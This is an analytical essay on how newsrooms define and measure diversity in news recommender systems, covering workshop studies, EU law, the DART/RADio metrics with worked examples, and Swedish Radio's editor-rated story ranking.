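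An up-to-date list of important topics would help, but the participants were sure that nobody at Ekstra Bladet would maintain one, so they suggested using AI. Vrijenhoek thinks this conflicts with their wish to understand the metrics fully, because an AI system would make that harder. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since an editor can check a short list of today's topics without knowing how the software produced it.

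The participants thought it was best to keep expired stories out of the candidate pool, but the dataset didn't show which stories had been replaced by later ones. An editorial dashboard would be of little use without controls. One participant asked what they could do if an algorithm performed badly, and the group wanted to test changes on a small number of readers first.

Political balance hardly figured in the metrics. One participant said it wasn't the newspaper's job to give every party equal time. Two other evaluations of recommenders for Ekstra Bladet used different standards. An earlier academic study examined which political actors readers saw, and the newspaper's public competition ranked systems by how well they predicted clicks.

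Several participants said the workshops were the first time they had spoken to colleagues from the other department. But no readers took part, and the moderator could not follow what participants said to each other in Danish. Vrijenhoek also warns that a recommender can reflect a newsroom's values without benefiting society, especially when the company depends on advertising to survive.

### The same words in other newsrooms

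In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) tested whether people in public service media agree on values more easily because they all work for the public. They interviewed people at three Dutch organisations (six at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation). They gave each person 15 items from the organisation's actual or potential catalogue and asked them to choose a diverse set of five while thinking aloud. They deliberately didn't explain what "diverse" meant or who the reader was.

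Nearly all the interviewees considered the category or topic of the items. They also mentioned difficulty, length, language, location, political views and the backgrounds of the people who made an item or appeared in it. Vrijenhoek's thesis reports 35 dimensions. The interviewees also differed on how to use them. Some chose items that were unlike each other, while others looked for single items that contained several views, such as a political programme with guests from most of the major parties. Some compared the selection with the user's habits, and some with society, either to mirror society or to make up for its inequalities.

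These ideas can lead to opposite instructions. The broadcaster wants people to recognise themselves in its programmes and also to learn about people unlike them. Under the first aim, a farmer would be recommended programmes about farming, and under the second, programmes about, say, students in Amsterdam. An engineer told only to provide "more diversity" wouldn't know which to choose. Sometimes the interviewees even wanted less variety. The news organisation, for example, wanted all its recommendations to be of high quality.

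The two interviewees at the news organisation saw diversity mainly as part of making the news. Journalists consider it when they choose events, assign reporters and include several perspectives in a story, so the recommender starts with a varied supply of articles, though it can still pick a narrow set from them. With only two interviewees there, the study can't show how common this view is, and the 15 items probably influenced what people at all three organisations thought of. Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that a standard definition of diversity is unlikely and that each organisation should work out its own.

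Commercial newspapers have similar disagreements, and people's jobs explain some of them. For *Safeguarding the Journalistic DNA* (2021), Bastian, Helberger and Makhortykh interviewed 17 people in 2018 and 2019 at Het Financieele Dagblad (FD), a Dutch financial daily, and the Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ), a Swiss newspaper. They gave each person cards with 34 values and asked which mattered most for a recommender. Trust was widely popular, but data scientists associated it with careful handling of data, user-experience researchers with transparency, and journalists and project managers with good journalism. If a chief editor asked for a recommender that readers could trust, these groups might work toward three different goals.

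Objectivity proved so hard to define that journalists suggested fairness instead. One example was a story about misconduct by the head of a large Dutch company. The editors thought they should publish it but worried that it would do too much damage to one person. In print, they could place such a story less prominently or leave out the large photo. A journalist couldn't see how a recommender would take this into account, since readers tend to find such stories very interesting. Engineers could let editors mark articles that the recommender shouldn't promote, but an editor would have to notice each case.

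Some FD journalists also felt they were losing part of their job. One said it hurt to hand over some autonomy but that this was what the system was for. The study included seven journalists, all from FD, so it can't show whether their colleagues in Zurich felt the same way.

### Who settles a disagreement

If nobody settles these disagreements, the engineers still have to deliver something, and business goals tend to take priority, as van Es and Nguyen found. According to Vrijenhoek's thesis, the company they studied was DPG Media, and the newsroom and technical team met in separate workshops. Participants thought recommenders could give readers a more balanced overview of the news, but some misunderstood what recommenders do. Companies also face practical limits. In the study by Kareem and colleagues, most interviewees named data or infrastructure as a major problem, and one company had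 a data science team of four generalists. A team like that is likely to build whatever it can already measure.

One solution is to let the chief editor decide. At the Dutch public news organisation, editors choose the front page and can switch the recommenders off at any time. This is quick, and it leaves the decision with people who already answer for what the organisation publishes. But after editors switch a recommender off, engineers still don't know what to build instead, and editors can do it only when they notice a problem. They can't check a separate list for every reader the way they can check one front page every hour.

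Departments can also negotiate these values, as they did at Ekstra Bladet. The discussion there exposed misunderstandings that an order from the chief editor would have left in place. Alaqabawy, Satwani and colleagues (2023) likewise argue that research on news recommenders has neglected journalists. However, negotiation takes time, and the result depends on who attends, which leaves out people who can't, especially readers.

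A newsroom that writes its own metrics can choose ones it already meets. Vrijenhoek takes this risk seriously, citing the complaint that companies define "AI ethics" to suit themselves. Vrijenhoek's thesis argues that a written metric at least commits a company to something specific, which outsiders can criticise even without seeing the code. This works only if the company publishes the definition, and preferably it would publish the scores too.

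Public media can also appeal to their public-service remit. The remit comes from outside the newsroom, so it can protect a value that neither the engineers nor the sales department would defend. But it is usually vague. Both the broadcaster and the news organisation in the Dutch study said they were "for and from everyone". The news organisation took this to mean that its news should be accessible to as many people as possible, while the broadcaster wanted different groups to recognise themselves and get to know each other. The broadcaster has tried to make its remit measurable with a daily survey in which viewers score programmes on criteria such as whether they include several perspectives. Commercial newspapers may reject the idea of a remit. A product owner at FD said the newspaper had no public role and served a specific group of readers.

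Finally, a publisher can let its readers decide. Interviewees in the study by Bastian and colleagues suggested giving readers control over their data, letting them turn personalisation off, or letting them change what the recommender shows. The last option was the most controversial. An NZZ product owner wanted readers to be able to ask for more of a topic, but one journalist objected that choosing between different interests is what journalism is. In the study by Kareem and colleagues, a data scientist said that every news site had tried full reader control and dropped it, partly because newsrooms found it harder to promote stories they considered important. That is one person's impression, and another organisation in the study was still interested in offering more control.

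Settings let readers depart from the publisher's choices, but someone still has to decide which settings exist and what the defaults are. A slider for "more viewpoints" also needs a definition of a viewpoint. Settings are therefore better for adjusting a policy than for replacing it, and an editor's veto is better for emergencies than for everyday decisions. Editors know what they mean by a term such as "viewpoint," but they probably have to negotiate its definition with engineers, who know what the data can show.

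### The charge of paternalism

At the Dutch library, some staff thought it was fine if people read only comics and manga, while others wanted to push them towards more highbrow books. A critic would call the second group paternalistic, since it wants to steer adults' choices for their own good. The same charge applies to a news site that sees a reader choose sport and promotes politics instead. Editors have always steered readers, but everybody could see the same front page and complain about it. With a personalised list, the publisher can use what it knows about each reader to steer them, and nobody else sees that list.

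Every ranking steers people, including one that maximises clicks, so publishers who rank by clicks have to defend their choice too. Defenders of ranking by editorial or democratic values can make this point, but it doesn't justify any particular alternative to clicks.

Clicks may not show what people want from a newspaper. Participants at Ekstra Bladet worried that someone given only relationship stories might view more pages and yet feel that the newspaper had lost its mix. An FD journalist described the job as making sure readers see relevant topics in which they are "not naturally interested". Some readers may well pay for that. Still, a publisher that claims to know what its readers really want should check, by asking them or by seeing whether they stay, because otherwise it can attribute its own preferences to them.

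The effect of recommending diverse stories also depends on whether readers can still easily find what they came for. The Dutch broadcaster says it should offer a diverse selection but leave users in charge of what they watch. A political story among the recommendations does little to limit the choice of readers who can easily find the sport they came for, but it limits them more if the list has only three places and the site is hard to search.

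Not all steering is paternalistic in the strict sense. A publisher might show readers an unfamiliar group's concerns because that group deserves a hearing, whether or not this benefits the readers. A critic could instead object that the publisher is using its readers for a social purpose they didn't choose. A public broadcaster can respond by pointing to its remit. A private newspaper can respond that readers know its mission and can cancel their subscriptions, but this is convincing only if the newspaper has told them what it is doing.

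For this reason, transparency is part of most defences. *Between personal and public interest* (2022) treats it as essential for telling a nudge that makes people reflect from manipulation of their choices. But a page explaining the system may not achieve much. One engineer told Kareem and colleagues that only one person, a student, had got in touch about the recommender in the first year after its launch. A short label beside the article, such as "a different view from those you usually read", would reach more people when it matters.

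### What European law requires

The main European rules on recommenders apply to platforms more than to news publishers. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options people have for changing them. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender.

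The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and spreads it to the public. A newspaper that recommends its own articles doesn't normally fit this definition, and the Act's introduction explains that a comment section may be too minor a feature to change that. A publisher that ran a substantial service for other people's posts could come under Article 27, unless it was a small company.

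The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, covers news publishers. Article 6 requires them to take the measures they consider appropriate to protect the independence of editorial decisions, but it doesn't prescribe a ranking or a definition of diversity. Article 5 goes further by requiring governments to ensure that public service media provide a plurality of information and opinions, impartially and in line with their remit.

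In 2023, the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, issued non-binding guidelines on the responsible use of AI in journalism. The guidelines address news organisations directly and cover how these organisations buy AI systems and use them with their audiences.

EU data protection law binds publishers and limits some of the more ambitious designs. It gives special protection to data on characteristics such as political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, which a publisher generally can't process without explicit consent or another specific exception. Vrijenhoek points out that helping readers recognise themselves in the news could require a system to predict these characteristics. The same rules would restrict a deliberative recommender that stored readers' political opinions.

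## From democratic models to diversity metrics

Once a newsroom has chosen a democratic model, it needs a way to check whether its recommender follows that model. In 2020, Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five metrics for this, which they later called the DART metrics, in the paper that also sets out principles for the four kinds of recommender. Calibration measures how much a list of recommendations differs from the reader's habits, and fragmentation measures how much different readers' lists differ from each other. Activation measures how emotional the articles are, representation measures which viewpoints they contain, and alternative voices measures how often people from minorities appear in them.

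Unlike intra-list distance, the DART metrics compare the list with an outside reference, which may be the reader's history, other readers' lists or the candidate pool. They also have no value that is best for every newspaper. High fragmentation, for example, is fine for a newspaper that follows the liberal model of democracy but a failure for one that follows the deliberative model.

### The original formulas

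To calculate calibration, software finds each category's share of the articles a reader has read and compares it with the category's share of the list. The formula is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

Calibration = sum over categories c of r(c) × log [r(c) / q(c)]

Here r(c) is the category's share of the reader's history and q(c) its share of the list. If the history is 70% sport and 30% politics and the list is split evenly, the score is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) = 0.12. A list with the same split as the history scores 0. Vrijenhoek and colleagues took the formula from Harald Steck and applied it to difficulty as well as topic, because a reader may want demanding articles about politics but simple ones about medicine.

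Fragmentation compares readers with each other. Software first groups articles about the same event into stories, so that two readers who get different reports on one flood have a story in common. It then goes down both lists and calculates A(d), the share of stories that the top d places have in common, giving less weight to lower positions:

Fragmentation = 1 − (1 − s) × sum over depths d of s^(d−1) × A(d)

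The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. If two readers get the same two stories in opposite order, A(1) is 0 and A(2) is 1. Fragmentation is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The final score is the average over all pairs of readers. A site with a million readers has about 500 billion pairs, so in practice developers have to use a sample.

Activation compares the list with the candidate pool:

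Activation = (average emotional strength of the list − average emotional strength of the pool) / 2

Sentiment software rates each article from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The metric ignores the sign, so a furious column and a jubilant one can both have a strength of 1. A positive result means the list is more emotional than the pool. Vrijenhoek and colleagues give the range as −1 to 1, but halving the difference between the list and the pool limits it to between −0.5 and 0.5. They assume that emotional articles move readers to act, but acknowledge that anger can also make people withdraw.

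Representation turns viewpoint diversity into a formula. It is again a KL divergence, this time between the viewpoints in the list and a target:

Representation = sum over viewpoints o of p(o) × log [p(o) / q(o)]

In this formula, q(o) is a viewpoint's share of the list and p(o) is the share it should have. A participatory recommender takes p(o) from the candidate pool. A deliberative one gives every viewpoint the same share, and a critical one inverts the pool's shares so that the rarest viewpoint gets the most space. Because p(o) depends on the democratic model, a score near 0 is good under all three. Software has trouble recognising opinions, so Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest counting mentions of political parties instead.

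For alternative voices, they adapted a fairness formula that others had used to check whether a system recommended loans from different regions equally often:

Alternative voices = (q⁺ / p⁺) / (q⁻ / p⁻)

Here q⁺ is the number of mentions of people from protected groups, such as ethnic minorities, in the list, and p⁺ is the number in the pool. q⁻ and p⁻ are the same counts for everyone else. Suppose the pool has 20 mentions of people from protected groups and 80 of others, and the list has 4 and 6. The score is (4/20) / (6/80), or about 2.7, so people from protected groups make up a larger share of mentions in the list than in the pool.

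The 2020 preprint contradicts itself about this metric. It first says that a higher score means a larger presence of minorities, which matches the formula. It later says that a score above 1 means more people from unprotected groups. Vrijenhoek's 2026 thesis, which includes the paper as a chapter, repeats the error. A developer who followed the incorrect sentence would mistake a list that leaves minorities out for one that promotes them.

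### What each model requires

*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) revised the metrics and restated the target for each model. A dash means the model has no target for that metric.

| Model | Calibration (topic) | Calibration (difficulty) | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Low | Low | High | – | – | – |
| Participatory | High | Low | Low | Medium | Proportional | Medium |
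| Deliberative | – | – | Low | Low | Equal | – |
| Critical | – | – | – | High | Inverse | High |

In this table, "low" calibration means that the recommendations diverge little from the reader's habits. The 2020 table reverses "low" and "high" because it describes how well the list fits the reader. Anyone who combines the two tables could easily build a recommender that does the opposite of what they intended.

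The targets are also vague. "Medium" activation for the participatory model means that some stirring articles are welcome but extreme ones aren't, and no number separates the two. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say they didn't intend RADio to provide thresholds or strict guidelines, so a newsroom that wants to know whether it has met its target will have to set the threshold itself.

The 2020 preprint has a second inconsistency, about fragmentation in the critical model. In the text, Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that this model calls for low fragmentation, because it draws attention to imbalances of power in society as a whole, but their table has a dash instead of a target. Suppose a broadcaster shows one reader a story about migrant farm workers and another a story about disabled tenants. This is acceptable according to the table, but according to the text both readers must see the same stories.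 The inconsistency remains in the thesis.

It also introduces an inconsistency in the deliberative model's target for alternative voices. One table gives the target as "medium", in line with a new remark that minorities should have equal representation under that model, but two later tables leave the same cell blank.

### From Kullback-Leibler to Jensen-Shannon

The original scores were hard to compare because their scales differed. Calibration could range from 0 to infinity, activation could be negative, and a score of 1 meant balance for alternative voices. Vrijenhoek and colleagues thought these differences would make editors less likely to adopt the metrics. RADio therefore defines all five metrics as divergences between two distributions, one for the recommended list and one for what the list is compared with. Calibration still compares the list with the reader's history, fragmentation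 compares it with another reader's list, and the other three compare it with the candidate pool.

KL divergence was unsuitable as the common formula because it can be infinite or very large. If three parties have 50%, 30% and 20% of the mentions in the pool, and a list gives them 70%, 30% and 0%, the KL divergence is infinite because the formula divides by zero. Developers can avoid this by mixing a little of the pool's distribution into the list's, but the score then depends on how much they mix in. It is about 1.1 with 1% and about 1.75 with 0.1%. The 2020 paper took the median of readers' calibration scores because a few huge values could dominate a mean.

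KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. If the list gives the parties 60%, 30% and 10%, the divergence is 0.068 from pool to list and 0.058 from list to pool. If fragmentation were measured this way, the distance from reader A to reader B would differ from the distance from B to A.

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence solves both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

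JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The average contains every party that appears in either distribution, so the formula never divides by zero. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no party appears in both. The list that leaves out the third party scores 0.112. Vrijenhoek and colleagues report the square root of the formula's result because it behaves like an ordinary distance, in that going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.

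### One list, three targets

The list that gives the parties 60%, 30% and 10% of its mentions shows how much the result depends on the democratic model. For a participatory newspaper, the target is the pool's split of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the average of the list and the target is 55%, 30% and 15%. The KL divergence from this average is 0.0143 for the target and 0.0168 for the list, and the mean of the two divergences is about 0.016.

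A deliberative newspaper would compare the same list with three equal shares. A critical newspaper's target has to be the inverse of the pool, but the 2020 paper gives no formula for inverting it. One way is to take the reciprocals of the shares (1/0.5 = 2, 1/0.3 = 3.33 and 1/0.2 = 5) and scale them to add up to 100%.

| Target | Shares of the three parties (%) | JS divergence | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
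| Proportional | 50, 30, 20 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| Equal | 33, 33, 33 | 0.076 | 0.276 |
| Inverse | 19, 32, 48 | 0.178 | 0.422 |

The list is close to the target for a participatory newspaper. The same list diverges 11 times as much from the critical target as from the participatory one.

The choice of formula for the inverse target makes little difference here. Swapping the shares of the largest and smallest parties gives 0.180 instead of 0.178. The choice matters much more when one party is tiny. If three parties had 60%, 39% and 1% of the mentions, using reciprocals would give the third party 96% of the list. Few supporters of the critical model would want that, since the party may be small because hardly anyone agrees with it, not because anyone has silenced it. A newsroom that uses an inverse target therefore needs to set an upper limit or decide which small parties count.

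These figures do not depend on the order of the articles. Among the original metrics, only fragmentation took order into account, although readers are much more likely to notice the first article than the tenth. RADio gives each article a weight of 1 divided by its position. Vrijenhoek and colleagues chose this discount, which is steeper than the one in NDCG, because people see only a small part of what a news site offers.

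Suppose a list has ten articles, each about one party: first six about the largest party, then three about the second largest, then one about the smallest. The discount changes the parties' shares from 60%, 30% and 10% to 84%, 13% and 3%, and the divergence from the proportional target rises from 0.016 to 0.103. If the smallest party's article came first, that party would have 34% of the weight. The pool usually has no order, so the discount doesn't change its shares. In a reader's history, recent articles count for more than old ones.

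### The test on MSN News readers

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried the metrics on the MIND records from MSN News. They compared four neural-network models with two baselines, ranking articles by clicks and picking them at random. The scores below are averages of the square root of the JS divergence for the top ten places, with the rank discount. The last row gives accuracy, measured by NDCG.

| Metric | NRMS | LSTUR | Most clicked | Random |
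|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | 0.566 | 0.585 | 0.653 | 0.664 |
| Calibration (difficulty) | 0.355 | 0.363 | 0.348 | 0.398 |
| Fragmentation | 0.887 | 0.905 | 0.892 | 0.944 |
| Activation | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.195 | 0.272 |
| Representation | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.258 |
| Alternative voices | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.070 |
| NDCG | 0.416 | 0.413 | 0.275 | 0.295 |

The neural models followed readers' topics more closely than the baselines did, which is what their developers trained them to do. Otherwise, the four neural models scored similarly, from 0.123 to 0.136 on representation and from 0.984 to 0.990 on intra-list distance. Vrijenhoek notes that the patterns were clearest for metrics with simple labels, such as an article's topic, and much less clear for those that needed elaborate processing. To measure alternative voices, for instance, the software counted anyone it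 couldn't match to a Wikipedia page as a minority voice.

The most-clicked baseline scored 0.892 on fragmentation, slightly more than NRMS, which is surprising because recommending popular articles should give readers a lot in common. The likely reason is that MSN News had already chosen a different set of candidates for each visit, rarely more than 20, and the baseline could only rank those. Many candidates also tied on clicks, often with zero or one, and the baseline broke these ties at random. The metric was therefore probably measuring MSN News's selection as much as the recommenders.

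The small number of candidates also made the rank discount essential. The recommenders only reordered the candidates, so a complete list had the same content as the pool. Without a discount or a cut-off, activation, representation and alternative voices would all have been 0.

Vrijenhoek also ran the test with KL divergence, on a sample of 35,000 users, and reports that the systems ranked in the same order. The published scores don't quite support this. On representation, the most-clicked list has the lowest score under KL but only the third lowest under JS. The random lists stand out under both, but their representation score is about ten times that of NRMS under KL and only twice under JS, probably because KL divergence so heavily penalises lists that leave a party out.

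### Why random lists diverge most

The random lists had the highest divergence on all six scores. They scored high on calibration because a random list ignores what the reader has read before, and on fragmentation because two random lists have little in common except by chance.

For the other metrics, a random selection scores above 0 because it matches the pool only on average, while individual lists differ from it. Take the pool in which three parties have 50%, 30% and 20% of the mentions, and suppose each reader gets one random article about one party. Out of ten readers, about five will get the largest party, three the second and two the smallest, so the lists together match the pool. But each list mentions only one party, and the average JS divergence is 0.43. Longer lists come closer to the pool's shares, though the rank discount partly cancels this because the first of ten articles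 has about a third of the total weight.

Chance can't be the whole explanation, because the neural models' lists were equally short and the random lists still scored twice as high on representation. Vrijenhoek doesn't explain the rest of the gap. The researchers made the random selection at a later processing stage than the other lists, which may have contributed.

A high score doesn't make random lists good. They are the worst choice for a liberal newspaper, which wants low calibration scores, and for a participatory one, which wants low fragmentation and proportional representation. Vrijenhoek also rejects them for a critical recommender, imagined as a website block called "A different perspective", even though they score best for it. The reason is that some random lists give the smallest party too much space and others give it none, so overall it gets no more attention than it had in the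 pool. Readers would also get articles that interest them less, as the random lists' NDCG score of 0.295, against 0.416 for NRMS, indicates.

The one-article example also shows a problem with scoring lists one at a time. Vrijenhoek and colleagues had only asked for balance across all recommendations, but RADio scores each list separately and then takes the average. A newspaper that gave each party its fair share over a week could still get a poor score every day, so a newsroom that wants weekly balance should measure it over the whole week. Vrijenhoek tested a version of calibration that combines a reader's lists over time, and scores fell by about 0.06 for the neural models and about 0.03 for the random lists.

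### Distance without direction

A divergence measures how far a list is from the pool but not in which direction. The original formulas for activation and alternative voices did show the direction, which RADio gave up to put all five metrics on one scale.

The loss is serious for alternative voices. Suppose people from protected groups account for 20% of the mentions in the pool. A list that raises their share to 40% has a JS divergence of 0.035, while a list that never mentions them scores 0.108. A critical recommender should score high, so the list that excludes protected groups appears better. The original formula gives 2.7 for the first list and 0 for the second.

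The meaning of "low" activation for a deliberative recommender also changed. In 2020, it meant that the recommended articles were calm. In RADio, it means that they are about as emotional as the articles in the pool. If most of a tabloid's articles are furious in tone, a list of similarly furious articles scores near 0, while a list of calm ones gets a high score, which counts against the recommender.

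Vrijenhoek and colleagues recognised part of this problem in 2020. They warned that a critical recommender can't simply maximise divergence from the pool's viewpoints, so they inverted the target instead. In the three-party example, maximising divergence would favour a list that mentions only the largest party (JS divergence of 0.311 from the pool) over one that follows the inverse target exactly (0.095). Yet in the thesis's discussion of the "A different perspective" block, Vrijenhoek treats high divergence from the pool as the aim for representation as well.

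Other researchers have reused the metrics in ways that need similar care. *D-RDW* (2025) presents a new recommendation method and uses articles from Ekstra Bladet. Parties and emotional tones have unequal shares in that dataset, so the paper treats large divergences from it as desirable. But in the three-party example, a perfectly equal list diverges from the pool by only 0.025, much less than the single-party list does. The method guards against absurd results by steering its lists towards a chosen distribution, but someone who saw only the divergence scores couldn't check this.

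Metrics with the same name can also make different comparisons. In *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), the alternative voices metric compares the frames of the suggested articles, meaning the angles from which they present an issue, with the frames in the reader's history, so its score doesn't show whether minorities appear. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) also adapts the metrics to frames. A shared name is not enough to make these scores comparable with the MIND results.

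A newsroom can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the shares next to the score. An editor who sees that minorities had 20% of the mentions in the pool and 40% in the list knows that the recommender increased their share.

### A biased pool and unrelated categories

Three of the five metrics measure recommendations against the candidate pool, so they can't detect a fault in the pool itself. If a newspaper never reports on a party that holds 20% of the seats in parliament, a recommendation list that also omits the party can match the pool perfectly and get a representation score of 0, the best possible result for a participatory recommender.

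Vrijenhoek suggests taking the target from an outside source instead, such as the parties' strength in government, competitors' articles or publicly funded media. This would reveal the missing party, but the recommender would have no articles about it to choose from, so even the best list would have a JS divergence of 0.108 from the parties' shares of seats. Engineers could spend months trying to reduce this remaining divergence, which only the newsroom can change. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) describes testing software that prints the best achievable scores for each dataset and target beside a recommender's actual scores. The difference shows how much a better ranking could still improve the scores.

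An outside standard also has to be justified. Seats in parliament leave out parties that narrowly missed getting in, and they don't change between elections even if public opinion does. Competing newspapers may all overlook the same things. An editor may have good reasons to prefer such a standard to the newspaper's own output, but it is no more neutral.

The formula also treats all categories as equally different. Suppose two left-wing and two right-wing parties each have a quarter of the mentions in the pool. One list divides its mentions evenly between the two left-wing parties, and another between one left-wing and one right-wing party. Both have a JS divergence of 0.311, even though most editors would object more strongly to the first list, which leaves out half of the political spectrum.

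Numerical scores cause a related problem. To compare the difficulty of articles, developers first have to sort the scores into bins, and two articles of nearly equal difficulty can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. The formula then treats them as no more alike than the easiest and the hardest article. The simplified code in Vrijenhoek's *RADio-* uses ten bins by default. Another formula could account for how close categories are, but someone would have to decide how far apart the parties stand, which is also a political judgement.

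How closely a recommender appears to follow readers' interests also depends on how finely the articles are categorized. When Vrijenhoek calculated calibration for MIND, the average for the same lists was about 0.6 with broad categories such as sport and about 0.8 with subcategories such as baseball. A common scale from 0 to 1 makes scores easier to read, but 0.6 on one metric is still not equivalent to 0.6 on another.

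### The formalism trap

Better formulas could fix some of these faults, but the formalism trap, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues warned about, is harder to avoid. They took the term from Andrew Selbst and other researchers on fairness in computing, who pointed out that a social concept's meaning can depend on procedure and context and can be disputed.

Alternative voices is probably the clearest example. The metric scores the same list differently depending on who counts as a minority, and there is no internationally agreed definition. A 1992 United Nations declaration covers national, ethnic, religious and linguistic groups, but many people would add disability, gender identity and sexual orientation. Vrijenhoek mentions one possible division between men and everyone else, which would protect women even though they aren't a minority.

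The metric counts mentions regardless of context, so if a newspaper reports that the police have arrested a migrant and quotes only the police, the migrant counts as an alternative voice without having said anything. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that people may appear in a negative light or only from someone else's point of view. A newspaper could therefore improve its score by recommending more crime stories about minorities, which is the opposite of what the critical model is for.

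The metrics leave out procedure altogether. Representatives of a minority might care less about their share of mentions than about whether anyone asked them how the newspaper should cover them, which no distribution of articles can show.

Newsrooms need metrics for such values because editors can't check every personalised list. In *RADio-*, Vrijenhoek defends simple and even "stupid" metrics because people can understand, criticise and improve them. This is a good argument as long as the newsroom explains what each metric leaves out. Vrijenhoek and colleagues likewise ask for full openness about how the metrics work, which data they use and how people should and shouldn't interpret them.

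The argument is weaker once a score becomes a target, because staff then have a reason to improve the number in whatever way is easiest. Vrijenhoek also warns of this. As a basic check, the newsroom could show editors and readers pairs of lists and ask which one has more viewpoints or gives minorities more of a say. If their answers regularly disagreed with the scores, the newsroom would need a different metric. The thesis leaves this comparison with human judgement to future research.

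## Civic importance scored by editors

A newsroom can have its editors rate the importance of every story, rather than computing it from the text, and use software to rank the stories by those ratings. Ekstra Bladet's hard-news metric did not reflect the sudden importance of drones. Editors' ratings could have helped, because an editor on duty that day would have known that drones had become important.

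### Swedish Radio's three ratings

Swedish Radio (SR), Sweden's national public broadcaster, has used a system of this kind since 2020. SR publishes news as audio clips, typically one or two minutes long, which people hear in playlists in an app or on SR's websites. Olle Zachrison, then head of digital news development at SR, described the system on a London School of Economics blog in 2020.

Before a clip goes out, an editor rates its news value, its life-span and how well it meets what the broadcaster calls "SR values". News value has four levels. An "extraordinary" story dominates the day, a "large" one is an SR exclusive or an event that concerns many people, a "standard" one gives new and relevant information, and a "light" one adds a curiosity to the mix. Life-span is short for sports news and traffic problems, long for investigations and in-depth analysis, and standard for most other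 stories.

For SR values, the editor considers whether the story comes from a place or community that SR rarely covers, whether it includes the voices of people affected, and whether the reporter was on location. The editor also considers whether the clip conveys strong emotions, whether it tells its story well in sound, and whether it grew out of a dialogue with listeners.

The software turns these ratings into a score and puts the highest-scoring clip at the top. It starts lowering each clip's score as soon as SR publishes the clip. In Zachrison's example, a significant story with high SR values starts with 25 points, enough to lead the list on a normal day. A couple of hours later, a new story with average ratings overtakes it.

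SR had about 40 news playlists and websites in 2020, and editors used to order the stories in all of them by hand. That September, its 26 local newsrooms began leaving the order to the software. Editors can still overrule it by changing a story's ratings, Zachrison told Hamburg Media School. To move a story up, an editor therefore has to claim something about it, for example that it is bigger than it first seemed.

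At launch, everyone who opened a playlist got the clips in the same order. Zachrison planned to let listeners get more clips from a particular area or catch up on the most important stories from a period they chose. Later, SR might base playlists on listeners' habits while respecting their right to remain anonymous. SR uses a separate recommendation tool, PEACH, from the European Broadcasting Union. According to The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?*, SR first adopted PEACH to show lists of popular podcasts.

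### How a score falls over time

The points and rates in this example are invented. A light story gets 5 points, a standard one 10, a large one 15 and an extraordinary one 30, and each SR value adds 2. The score then halves every hour for a short life-span, every two hours for a standard one and every eight hours for a long one:

Score = starting points × 0.5^(hours since publication / half-life)

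| Story | Ratings | 7:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 | 13:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A village will lose its health centre | Large, five SR values, standard life-span | 25.0 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| Investigation into care homes | Large, two SR values, long life-span | 19.0 | 16.0 | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| Accident closes a bridge | Standard, no SR values, short life-span | 10.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Council passes its budget (published at 10:00) | Standard, one SR value, standard life-span | – | – | 12.0 | 4.2 |

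The health centre story leads at 7:00, but the investigation has overtaken it by 9:00 and the budget story overtakes it at 10:00. Life-span matters more here than an extra SR value. One more SR value would raise the budget story from 12 points to 14 and delay its decline by only 27 minutes. If the editor had given the health centre story a long life-span, it would have taken eight hours instead of two to lose half its points.

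If editors rate every story the same, the formula starts all the scores at the same level and lowers them at the same rate. The newest story then always comes first, an order that doesn't require ratings. SR had a milder form of this problem. Zachrison reports that local desks were reluctant to use the whole scale and rated most items "standard", which made the mix less dynamic.

Someone who tunes in at 13:00 finds the health centre story third, although it was the biggest story of the morning and may be new to them. Two product managers at the Norwegian media company Schibsted (2023) describe this as a possible problem for society, because someone who visits a news site at 11:00 and someone who visits at 15:00 can get completely different ideas of the day's main stories. When the score depends only on the time, a story drops in the ranking even for people who haven't heard it. SR's planned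 catch-up feature would help if people used it.

### What an editor can judge

Editors can judge some things that the DART metrics measure poorly. An editor who listens to a clip can tell whether people from a minority speak in it or whether the reporter only mentions them. The "extraordinary" rating also provides a burglar alarm based on a person's judgement of the event.

The SR values still favour one idea of public service over others. Several concern how a reporter tells a story more than what the story is about. A reporter who spent a week reading a hospital's accounts and found a large deficit might earn none of them, while a lively report from a village fair could earn three or four. The news value rating should make up for this, since the deficit is "large" and the fair is "light", but how well it does so depends on how many points each rating carries. Strong emotions also raise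 a clip's score, which fits the participatory and critical models of democracy much better than the deliberative one.

Rating clips one at a time also can't ensure balance or variety, because these are properties of the whole list. If the five best clips of the day are all about the same flood, they will all go to the top. To break them up, an editor would have to lower ratings that were correct for each clip. A newsroom that wants varied lists therefore needs another rule or metric too.

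### The 32,600 clips

Zachrison told The Fix that, in an analysis of 32,600 SR clips, stories with both a high news value and high SR values had 30–40% higher listenership. This correlation doesn't show that the ratings or the SR values caused the extra listening.

The main reason is that the score determines a clip's place in the playlist, and clips near the top get more listeners whatever they are about. Suppose 10% of the audience leaves after each clip. The first clip then has 37% more listeners than the fourth, even if the order is random. An effect of that size could account for the whole difference.

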